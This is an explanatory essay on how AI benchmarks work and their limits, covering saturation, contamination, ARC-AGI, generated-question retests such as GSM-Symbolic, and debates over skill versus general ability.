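# Why task-by-task benchmarks give a narrow picture of AI progress, and what they fail to measure

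## How benchmark scores came to stand for AI progress

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. An item is one question or task, such as a photograph to label, a sentence to transcribe, or a program to repair. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), a survey of the field, counts benchmarking as one of six main ways to evaluate AI, but it is the one that reaches the public. When the American company OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed about forty scores on subjects from web browsing to medicinal chemistry, many of them beside the scores of rival models. News reports repeated the scores, and The Next Web (2026) reported a 99.9% in abstract reasoning among other "striking numbers".

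Critics say scores like these give a narrow picture of progress. To judge whether they are right, we need to know something about how benchmarks work, which a small invented example is enough to show.

### A benchmark in miniature

A mail-order firm wants software that sorts customers' letters into complaints, orders and questions. A clerk sorts 1,000 old letters by hand. The firm gives 800 of them, with the clerk's labels, to anyone who wants to build the software. These are the training data, which builders may use however they like. The other 200 letters are the test data. Each finished program labels these 200, and its score is the percentage of its labels that match the clerk's. The firm posts the scores on a public ranking, the leaderboard. Testing on separate letters guards against memorising, because a program that had only stored the 800 training letters would score perfectly on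 those but fail on new ones.

Now suppose the 200 test letters leak onto the web and one builder's program trains on a copy. Researchers call it contamination when a system's training data contains test items or close copies of them. It is hard to rule out for language models because they learn from huge collections of web text that nobody has read through. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a history of benchmarking, mentions a common training dataset that contained test examples from GLUE, a well-known benchmark of English comprehension.

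Under the firm's rule, only the final label counts. A program that files every letter containing the word "broken" under complaints gets the same point, when the label is correct, as one that takes the whole letter into account. Scoring the final answer or end state and ignoring how the program reached it is called outcome grading.

The firm might also ask a second clerk to sort the 200 letters. If she agrees with the first clerk on 94% of them, that figure is a human baseline, the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same test. A program can beat a human baseline while still scoring well below 100%. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reports that the best model scored 84.3% on a challenge with open-ended questions about images, compared with about 80% for people.

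After a year, the five best sorters all score between 95% and 97%. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for it to separate them. The standard error of a score measures how much it varies by chance with the choice of items. For a score *s* on *n* items, it is roughly √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). On 200 letters, the standard error is 1.2 points for a score of 97%, 1.5 points for 95%, and about 2 points for the difference between them. The leader's two-point margin is therefore about one standard error, and statisticians usually require about two to call a difference real.

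Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this reasoning into an index and applied it to 60 language-model benchmarks. They consider a benchmark saturated when the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the test seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that limit, they call it stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

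The count of 29 saturated benchmarks is less certain than it looks. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of items, so a 200-item test enters the formula as if it had 14. When they used the full number instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories, though the order from least to most saturated hardly changed. The index also counts scores that bunch together at any level, so some of the 29 may be benchmarks on which progress has stalled. Saturation on a sound test may also mean that systems have mastered the task, which would be good news.

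### From punch cards to product launches

Around 1960, several American laboratories were building machines to read handwriting, each tested only by its makers. Highleyman and Kamentsky, two researchers at Bell Labs, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. Orr and Kang write that one published method, whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy, reached only 19.6% on these characters. Bledsoe, one of those inventors, later trained his program on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, probably the first documented split into training and test data. Highleyman mailed the cards to anyone who paid for copying and postage, though he called them an incomplete and temporary standard.

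Benchmarking became official in the 1980s. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had funded AI in the 1960s with few conditions and got few results, and the funding largely stopped in the 1970s. It resumed in 1986 under a programme manager, Charles Wayne, using what is now called the Common Task Framework, in which everyone works on the same precisely defined task with the same data and a neutral government bureau runs the evaluation.

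*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) set out the rules for an early trial of this approach in speech recognition. About half of the recorded speech was for training. The National Bureau of Standards picked 100 sentences from the rest for systems meant to understand any speaker, and another 100 for systems fitted to one voice. A sentence counted as correct only if every word was right. The rules forbade laboratories to tune their systems by repeatedly running the test material, but they allowed so many exceptions that Pallett conceded the result would be training on the test. Laboratories also had to report how long their systems took. In the live sessions, a person read sentences aloud to the machine, and only three to five were completed in half an hour.

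Accounts of what followed differ. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says that the 1987 test showed the AI of the day doing no better than "dumb" statistical methods, and that this helped bring on a long slump in funding. Orr and Kang say that DARPA's framework won funders back, because officials could read a score without relying on an engineer's word. Both accounts could be true if the people who lost funding were not the ones who gained it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits the framework with helping to move the field from hand-written rules to machine learning, in which programs pick up patterns from data.

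The habit then spread well beyond DARPA through machine learning. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a graduate student named David Aha put a collection of datasets online in the late 1980s for anyone to download. The book also describes how an annual image classification contest, run from 2010 to 2017 on the ImageNet dataset, became the showcase for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The turning point came in 2012, when an eight-layer network beat all other entries by a wide margin. A decade later, scores had nearly stopped rising. The best ImageNet accuracy was 91% in 2021 and rose by a tenth of a percentage point the next year, according to Stanford HAI.

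By then attention had moved to language models, which can attempt almost any task put into words, and to tests such as MMLU, which has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that chief executives recite their MMLU figure to shareholders. When Google launched its Gemini models in late 2023, it reported results on more than 50 benchmarks and announced a score above human performance on MMLU. Benchmarks are now replaced quickly. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, lists MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, under "Legacy Evaluations" on its method page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. In November 2026, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked the newest models on a benchmark they had published the same month, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

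Over these sixty years, people used benchmark scores to support increasingly broad claims. Highleyman wanted to know which of several programs read handwriting best. DARPA wanted to know whether its contractors were making progress on a task it had chosen. Developers now cite scores in launch announcements as evidence that a model is more intelligent than the last one. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* argues that benchmarks were not built to support this sort of claim.

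### FrontierMath, from hard to nearly full marks

FrontierMath shows how fast scores on a benchmark can now go from one end of the scale to the other. The research organisation Epoch AI launched it in November 2024 (Miller, 2026, *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*), with original problems written by professional mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. All but twelve of the problems are private to guard against contamination, though OpenAI, which paid for the work, has access to some of them. The model is told to explain its reasoning, but only its final answer counts, for one point if correct and none otherwise.

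By October 2025, the models had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. GPT-5 Pro led on Tier 4, the hardest part, with 6 of 48 problems, or about 13%, by Aigazine's count. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led on June 12, 2026, with 88% on a corrected version of Tier 4. In September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra's score as 97.6% and wrote that the model "saturates" the test. That score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems now in Tier 4.

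By the stricter definition of Akhtar and colleagues, it was a little early to call FrontierMath's Tier 4 saturated. In OpenAI's own table, the fifth-placed model scores 73.2% on Tier 4, more than three standard errors behind Astra even on so few problems, so the test could still separate the leading model from weaker ones. It can no longer show how much better the next leader is, because the top score can rise by only one problem. The same table has a clearer case of saturation in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which all six models score between 92.6% and 96.0%. Epoch AI had already announced a successor to FrontierMath on September 1, made of 68 problems that no mathematician had solved.

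### The charges, and what "progress" means

Critics of benchmark-driven reporting make five charges:

1. The items are fixed, so a score covers those questions and leaves out the endless variations that a user might bring.
2. Each benchmark covers a single task, and success at one task may tell little about the next.
3. The score omits what it cost in computing, data, money and human labour.
4. Only the final result counts, so a sound method, a shortcut and a lucky guess earn the same mark.
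5. Human performance sets the goal, although matching people may be the wrong target for a machine.

Competition for benchmark scores also distorts what researchers choose to work on. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) warns that "that which goes unmeasured is often neglected". Its examples include efficient use of computing and data, novelty, generality, and how easily others can reproduce a result. The paper calls for measuring more, including the resources a result requires, rather than abolishing benchmarks. Hardt accepts most of the familiar complaints about benchmarks but still holds that competition over them drove the field forward.

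Some of the disagreement comes from the word "progress", which can mean higher scores, greater ability or greater usefulness. An ability here is a property of a system that explains and predicts its success across many tasks. The letter sorter's score rises if it gets 194 letters right instead of 190. Its ability has grown if it also does better on another firm's letters, or on a fourth category that the clerk invents next month. It has become more useful if it saves the clerk time.

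Benchmark scores and usefulness do not always improve together. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered a million dollars for a program that predicted customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own. A team won in 2009 with a blend of 104 algorithms, but Netflix never put it into service. Orr and Kang give two reasons: the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work, and the company had meanwhile turned to streaming, where it could see what people watched and ratings mattered less. A system can also become more useful in ways its score does not show. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% against 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulations it also cut the time per task from about 75 minutes to about 40, an improvement the score does not reflect.

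Benchmarks can give a narrow picture of AI progress without making systems look better than they are. They may leave out strengths as well as weaknesses, so they can also understate progress. Errors in a benchmark can also make models look less capable than they are, as happened with FrontierMath. After an audit found errors in 42% of its problems, Epoch AI addressed them in a corrected version in June 2026 and reported similar rankings but higher scores across the board.

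Both errors can occur in one test. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. Because models might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0% on that. The newer items may be harder, but the 100% still didn't show mastery of the skill. GPT-5.6 Sol fell further, from 78.5% to 5.5%. Astra led Sol by 21.5 points on the old version and 33.5 on the new one. The old version therefore overstated Astra's skill and, because scores stop at 100%, also hid part of its lead.

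## Why skill at a task differs from ability

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on old software flaws but 39% on recent ones, though both appear to require the same skill. Years before Astra existed, researchers explained how such gaps can arise, and three of their arguments still shape the debate. These arguments date from a time when most AI systems did one job, so they need to be re-examined for models that attempt almost anything.

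### A score belongs to a system and a test together

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo distinguishes two ways to evaluate AI in *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2016). Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does a particular job. Ability-oriented evaluation describes the system by its cognitive abilities, such as reasoning or learning from examples. An earlier version of the article, Hernández-Orallo's *AI Evaluation* (2014), writes the usual benchmark score as a weighted average:

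Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

Here π is the system, M is the set of items, and the sum runs over every item μ in M. R(π, μ) is the system's result on item μ, E is the expected value (a system may answer differently on different tries), and p(μ) is the item's weight. The weights add up to one.

No part of this formula depends on the system alone. Suppose the mail-order firm's letter sorter labels 98% of complaints correctly but only 60% of questions. It scores 90.4% on a test with four complaints for every question, but 67.6% if the proportions are reversed.

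With few added assumptions, a score can still estimate how a system will do on more items from the population that the test items came from. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* gives sufficient conditions for this: the test items are independent of the system, they are independent random draws from that population, and there are enough of them. Next month's letters to the same firm come close to meeting these conditions, but another firm's letters do not. Predicting results for the other firm requires an extra assumption and evidence for it.

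An ability explains success across many tasks. Hernández-Orallo adds that a system without the ability does worse on them, though having it may not be enough to succeed. Driving a car, for example, takes spatial ability and other things too. Researchers can't observe an ability directly, so they infer it from results, and the inference fails if the system had another way to get them.

Another way is the "big switch", in which a program recognises the kind of problem and runs a solution that its programmer stored for it. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that answered IQ tests this way. It averaged 96 over twelve tests, within the normal human range. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on nine tests, but 59, 60 and 84 on the other three. Sanghi and Dowe had seen the kinds of question beforehand and said that the program was not intelligent. A psychologist would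 expect a person with an IQ of 108 to cope with most school subjects and most jobs, but the program's 108 on one test did not even predict its results on other IQ tests.

The example proves that a system can score high without having the ability, but not that this is common. The difference between skill and ability also matters less to someone who only wants the task done. Hernández-Orallo calls task-specific evaluation the right kind for applications in engineering and medicine. A hospital that buys software to find fractures needs to know how many it finds on X-rays like the hospital's own, not whether it could learn other tasks.

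When Hernández-Orallo wrote, no system could do, or learn to do, all the tasks at which machines had matched people, so it was realistic to explain their success by a separate trick for each task. That is a poor explanation for a language model that attempts forty benchmarks, because nobody wrote separate code for each. But his distinction between skill at a task and ability now applies to more systems. He held that specialised systems call for task tests and general ones for ability tests, and *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, repeats the point. People will bring a general assistant problems that no benchmark contains, and for those they need to know what it can handle rather than what it has already done.

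### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that skill at a task depends heavily on prior knowledge and experience. Developers can give a machine more of both by writing in more rules or collecting more training data. With enough of either, even a system that generalises badly can reach almost any level of skill, and its score will not show how it got there.

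We don't notice this problem with people because nobody is born knowing chess. A strong player must have acquired the skill through a general capacity to learn, so chess is fair evidence of that capacity. A chess program may have got its skill from its programmers. Chollet concludes that intelligence should mean efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, his measure is:

intelligence = the average, over a range of tasks, of GD / (P + E)

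All three quantities are fractions of the information in a task's solution, meaning the shortest program that performs the task well enough.

- P, for priors, is how much of that information the system had before training.
- E, for experience, is how much relevant new information it received in training.
- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is how much of the solution remains unexplained by the shortest program that fits the training examples.

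A task the system never learns to do well enough adds zero. Chollet's full version also weights tasks by their value and averages over different courses of training.

Two hypothetical programs, Rulebook and Learner, sort a firm's letters into complaints, orders and questions. Rulebook contains hundreds of rules that its makers wrote by hand, while Learner starts with very little built in. Both score 95%, so they tie on the leaderboard. The firm then adds a fourth category, thank-you notes, with a few examples, and only Learner reaches 95% on the new task.

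| System | Three categories | Fourth category | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | 0.4 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.4 | not learned: 0 | 0.2 |
| Learner | 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 | 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1.0 | 0.9 |

Rulebook's makers can respond by writing rules for thank-you notes. If that raises its priors on the new task to 0.8 and it needs 0.2 from the examples, it scores 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6 on that task, and its average rises to 0.5. The two programs are level on the leaderboard again, but Learner is still well ahead by Chollet's measure because the new rules count as priors.

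Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system. No general procedure finds the shortest program for a task, although approximations exist, and nobody knows how much of a given solution was already in a language model's training text. The formula is useful mainly for showing what a test should control for.

The definition is also debatable. Learning efficiency matters a great deal for people because each person has to start from nothing. A company can train a model once and copy it as often as it likes, so a skill that took an enormous amount of data to acquire may still be cheap to use. Chollet partly accepts this, calling task performance a perfectly appropriate measure if the whole aim is to handle the task as specified. He objects to using it for systems that must deal with situations their makers did not plan for, such as domestic robots and personal assistants. The hospital could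 also face an unplanned situation if it replaced its X-ray machine.

### ARC-AGI from 2019 to 2026

Chollet published a benchmark alongside his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle and draw only on basic knowledge that Chollet thinks people are born with. He designed the benchmark to limit two terms in his formula, priors and experience, because it cannot measure them.

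ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that now runs the series, credits the series with pinpointing the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. A harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's competition and the best scored 24% on the private test set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the next competition with 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%, in results released on December 4, 2026.

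It is hard to say how much of that rise reflects ability in Chollet's sense. Chollet and colleagues had already warned that reasoning models' performance depends on how well their knowledge covers the domain, and that this creates new forms of contamination. A model may have practised on thousands of similar puzzles even if it has never seen the test items.

Some much smaller systems start with far less knowledge. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a model trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only about a thousand ARC puzzles. The model scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions another small model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. By Chollet's formula, such a system could deserve more credit than one that scores twice as high after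 training on a large part of the web, even though a ranking by score places it far down the list.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but gets no rules and no stated goal. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number taken by people who are new to the game. A system gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline. The scoring therefore counts the part of what Chollet calls experience that a system gains during play, but not what the model knew beforehand.

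The best verified score on ARC Prize's private games was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July, from GPT-5.6 Sol. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. With a "provider adapter", the model also keeps its earlier reasoning between requests. The later scores in this table come from Faisal.

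| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Gaps of 30 to 48 points are a problem if a score is supposed to reveal an ability of the model. The Decoder reports that Chollet sees general intelligence as facing any new task and solving it independently, so a model should not need hand-crafted prompts or other special help. That is a reasonable objection to some of the high scores. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. The harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%, partly by rerunning games with low scores and keeping the better result. People devised the method, so by Chollet's reasoning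 some of the skill came from them rather than the model.

The objection is weaker against the provider adapter, which contains no knowledge of the games and only keeps the model from losing its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled by Sol's low scores, since the same model had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The two settings let the model retain its reasoning and condense long histories. With them, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first, so its official score had understated what it could do. By September, the method that people had built into a harness was also less necessary. ARC Prize observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact logical rules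 and inventing a shorthand to plan its moves.

The early ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence for Chollet's distinction. Models with excellent marks on university-level exams scored below 1% on games that people could solve without instructions. Later scores are harder to interpret. ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for models for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for less than two, and ARC-AGI-3 for under six months if results using the adapter count. Either models became much better at learning new things, or developers learned how to prepare them for this family of tests, and we can't tell which from a high score alone.

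Other evidence suggests that a good part of the gain is real. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In the same year, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had no known proof for a model to memorise. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team thinks this work draws on the same skills of setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

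Hernández-Orallo predicted this pattern when discussing a proposal to give machines IQ tests. He expected the organisers to pick questions that were hard for machines, and to have to keep replacing them as machines improved. ARC Prize openly takes this approach with its ARC-AGI series, which it says aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether a system can come up with new ideas. A system that gets a perfect score on one test may still have a gap that another test would reveal.

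### Can a collection of tasks stand for "general" understanding?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) doubt that testing more widely would be enough to address these problems. The title of their paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

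Raji and colleagues apply the comparison to ImageNet, whose makers described it as the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world, and to GLUE, whose G stands for "general". They argue that an ability such as understanding language covers an open-ended range of situations, while a dataset is a finite selection from particular places and times. To test the general ability, a benchmark's makers would have to choose tasks systematically or with the help of a theory of that ability, but they often used whatever data they could easily get. Raji and colleagues conclude that such a benchmark lacks construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

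The museum image puts the weight on finiteness, but that is the less serious half of the problem. An opinion poll questions a thousand people and gives a fair estimate for millions, because the pollster has some way of drawing a representative sample. Nobody has a list of all the uses of language from which to draw one. Raji and colleagues are more convincing on how researchers choose tasks. They cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that legions of researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms from two popular datasets, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. (How common weak task selection is among language-model benchmarks is something that a later review of 445 of them examined.)

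Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a wide enough collection of tasks reveals an ability even if the tasks are an imperfect sample. Psychologists found general factors in human intelligence in a similar way, by noticing that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. If a model succeeds at translation, law, chemistry and programming, a shared ability may well be a simpler explanation than many unrelated skills.

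This reply works only if the tasks differ from one another. Hernández-Orallo points out that trying 200 different problems once gives more information than trying 20 problems ten times, and he recommends grouping similar problems and drawing some from each group. He also warns that psychologists worked out which questions reflect which abilities by testing only humans, so a question that draws on reasoning in a person may draw on memory in a machine. The ADeLe scales, which rate questions by the abilities they demand, are one attempt to address this problem.

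A more radical doubt is whether a general ability can exist at all. The "no free lunch" theorems in computer science show that, under certain assumptions, no method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Hernández-Orallo answers that those assumptions do not hold in the real world. They require, for instance, that a problem and its exact opposite be equally likely, so that every pattern is as likely to break as to continue. Some methods can be better overall where patterns usually continue.

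When Raji and colleagues wrote, researchers commonly trained a system further on each benchmark's own training data before testing it. Even then, they granted that GLUE could in principle test something well defined, which was whether knowledge of a language gained on one task carries over to another. General-purpose models make that kind of test easier to run. When one does well on a task that nobody prepared it for, the result is direct evidence of transfer and weakens an argument framed around single-task systems. But that evidence depends on nobody having prepared the model, and developers know which benchmarks will appear in the next launch announcement and can prepare models for them.

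*The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats whether a benchmark score shows a wider ability as a question to settle case by case. To claim progress in image classification from an ImageNet score, researchers have to show that the results carry over to other image sets and that the chosen task represents the wider one. The claim is as strong as their evidence for both. Providing that evidence is more demanding than adding another thirty benchmarks to a table, but a varied table does offer some protection against misreading a single score. In July 2026, someone who knew only that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 would have thought it a weak reasoner, and its record in mathematics would have corrected the mistake.

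## Retests with new and generated questions

Even a varied set of benchmarks consists of fixed questions, and a model may do well on them for reasons that don't carry over to other questions of the same kind. Researchers can check this by keeping the task and changing the questions. Some collect a new test set using the original procedure. Others write a program that turns one old question into many new ones, a method called generated variation. Scores often fall in both kinds of retest, and researchers disagree about why.

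### Fresh test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset with ten categories such as frogs and ships. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could, gathering 10,000 new photographs for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. When they ran existing classifiers on the new photographs, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

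The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. A gain of one point on the old photographs went with a gain of more than one point on the new ones, so the best classifiers tended to lose the least. This is evidence against the suspicion that years of competition on the same test photographs had produced gains that wouldn't carry over to new ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the lower scores to slightly harder photographs. When they picked the photographs whose labels human annotators agreed on most readily, accuracy rose a little above its original level. The way the photographs were selected could therefore change a score by more than ten points, even though the task stayed the same.

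The most studied test of this kind for language models is GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school maths problems that need only the four basic operations. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the old ones on the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them. Models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Some model families did worse at almost every size, and models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests contamination. The leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop.

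Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt went further from the original in *ImageNot* (2024). They built a dataset as large as ImageNet with entirely different categories, and chose the pictures by their web captions instead of having people check them. They then trained the best-known network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, although their accuracies were quite different.

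These retests support rankings much more strongly than absolute scores. A classifier that is 90% accurate on one set of photographs may not be on another, but if it beats a second classifier on the first set, it usually does so on the other too. ImageNot provides the more surprising evidence that rankings hold, but it gave every design the same training data. Developers of language models choose their own, so a model can rank higher because it was better prepared for the test, and statisticians have tried to adjust for that.

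### How a template makes new questions

Hand-written questions are slow to produce. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-Symbolic*, replaced the writers with templates. Their worked example begins with a GSM8K problem about a woman called Sophie, who gets out toys for her nephew:

- **The original.** Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The number of balls is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.
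- **The template.** Blanks replace the name, the relative and the numbers. The three counts *x*, *y* and *z* may each run from 5 to 100 and the answer from 85 to 200. The total must equal *x* + *y* + *z* + the answer, which keeps the question solvable.
- **A variant.** Suppose the program draws the name Maria, a cousin, the counts 47, 62 and 28, and the answer 96. The total is then 233, and a model has to work out 233 − 137 = 96.

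This template allows about 100 million combinations of numbers, and the program supplies the right answer to each. The ranges change the problem slightly, because every variant has a larger total and a larger answer than the original question. The total is at least 100, up from 62, and the answer is at least 85, up from 14.

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, wrote 100 such templates and generated 50 variants from each. They checked the templates with a program, read ten samples from each, and reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. They then tested 25 models, mostly open ones with 2 to 27 billion parameters, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview.

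### What GSM-Symbolic found

Scores fell on the new questions, by as little as 0.3 points for GPT-4o and as much as 9.2 points for an early Mistral model. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the 100 original questions was higher than the model's typical score on the variants. Changing only the names made little difference. Google's Gemma2-9b-it, for example, scored 87.0% on the originals, 88.6% with new names, 83.1% with new numbers and 79.1% with both.

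Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the questions longer. A problem about the price of a phone call might gain a cheaper rate after 25 minutes and then a discount on large bills. In a separate test, they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

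| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two further steps added | Points lost with an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 32.0 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0% | 82.5% | 53.1% | 57.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 62.5 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 63.0 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current language models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate the reasoning steps in their training data. They argued that changing the names in a problem would not affect how well a schoolchild who understood the mathematics did.

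The columns of the table support this to very different degrees. The fourth column is weak evidence about how models reason, because longer problems are harder for anybody. The third column is the proper test of whether models depend on particular questions, and there the strongest model in the table lost only a tenth of a point. The main support therefore comes from the questions with irrelevant clauses, where even o1-preview, the most robust model, lost 17.5 points.

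### The re-examinations of 2026

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the names-and-numbers test again on 20 of the open models. They left out the four OpenAI models and the irrelevant clauses. Their complaint was statistical: 50 variants of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that finds the toy problem hard will probably find all its variants hard. Their model gives each template a difficulty of its own:

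log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* · *V* + *u*

Here *V* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, *u* is the template's difficulty, and *b* measures the effect of being a variant. To see how much *b* could vary by chance, they resampled the templates 2,000 times and refitted the model each time.

Eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. Running 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold should produce about one false alarm by chance. After a correction for this, only Microsoft's small phi-2 still showed a significant change, falling from 60.0% to 39.7%.

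These figures do not rule out an effect on the other 19 models. With only 100 original questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so the test could easily miss a real drop of 5. Of the 20 changes, 19 were drops, and the average was 5.3 points. Such agreement would be very unlikely if each model's result were an independent coin toss, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because all 20 models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happen to be a little easier than their variants, every model's score will drop.

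Długosz and colleagues found a reason to think they are easier. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not grow significantly, but a comparison of all the whole numbers in the two sets showed a clear shift towards larger ones. To measure what this did, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a number load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. Sophie's original problem has a load of 5.1 and the variant about Maria 7.3. Under the original prompt, a higher load predicted more mistakes in four of the eight affected models. Once they allowed for load, the effect of being a variant was no longer significant in four of the eight. (Adding a second factor to a model also makes it harder for the first to reach significance, so this does not show that large numbers explain the whole drop in those four.)

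When Długosz and colleagues asked phi-2 to write a short Python program instead of doing the arithmetic itself, it scored 63.0% on the original questions and 66.6% on the variants, and its 20-point drop disappeared. It seems phi-2 could work out which steps to take but had been getting the arithmetic wrong. For two other models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns.

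The models' rankings changed little here as well. Calculated from the accuracies that Długosz and colleagues report, the rank correlation between the 20 models' results on the originals and on the variants is 0.97, where 1 would mean the same order. Phi-2 fell from ninth place to thirteenth, and no other model moved more than three places. However, the models' accuracies on the originals ranged from 10% to 91%, and the ranking of more closely matched models would change more easily.

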